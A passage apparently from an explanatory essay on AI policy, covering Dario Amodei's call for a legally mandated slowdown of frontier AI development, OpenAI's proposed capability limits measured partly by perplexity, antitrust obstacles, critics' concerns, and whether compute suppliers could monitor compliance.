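The second figure is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Both figures are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. But only the longer wait would put a company more than a year behind if its competitors didn't adopt it too, which is why Amodei wants a law.

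Developers would also need a way to know whether the others were complying. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. Embedded evaluators could help. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed that developers agree on a series of capability limits and prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one.

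OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the model's average loss per token, so a model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to 0.2 lowers the perplexity to 5. OpenAI plans to publish its own progress on this measure. But reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI built GPT-5 largely by improving post-training, so a limit based on perplexity alone might have missed much of the gain. OpenAI would also use other tests.

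Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors that agree to limit what they develop may break it. Amodei therefore wants the US government to grant a waiver that would let laboratories cooperate until Congress regulates them, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* Trump's opposition to a slowdown makes the waiver harder to get.

Some critics do not trust the companies to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives create a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei is proposing the rules while his company is winning. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects to regulation too, because large laboratories can afford lawyers and could use the rules to shut out newcomers. Their concern is justified because companies legally allowed to agree on slower development could also use the agreement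 to protect their market. An outside body that published its tests and thresholds would make this easier to detect.

### Could compute suppliers help enforce it?

Only a few companies can supply enough chips for a frontier training run, so monitoring through them is an obvious way to check whether developers are keeping an agreement. A supplier could report every run above a certain size, or provide the capacity only after an evaluator approves the developer's safeguards. Take-or-pay contracts would reduce the supplier's losses on unused capacity.

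The suppliers are poorly placed to judge compliance, however. Google, Amazon and SpaceX also compete with Anthropic, so any of them could use a safety rule as an excuse to delay a rival. Google also runs its own data centres on chips it designs, so no other cloud company could enforce a limit on it. Suppliers would therefore be more useful providing records to an independent regulator than enforcing the rules themselves.

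Compute suppliers' records would not reveal everything a developer does. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, which can look similar to serving customers. A developer with several suppliers could divide a run among them, so each would see only part of it. Small experiments would also fall below any sensible reporting threshold, though researchers use them to find better methods.

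American suppliers have even less control over Chinese developers that own their chips or use Huawei's. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would tighten controls on chips. The bills might slow Chinese developers but would not make them party to an agreement. If China stayed outside the agreement, a slowdown enforced through American suppliers could delay the frontier by roughly the length of the American lead.
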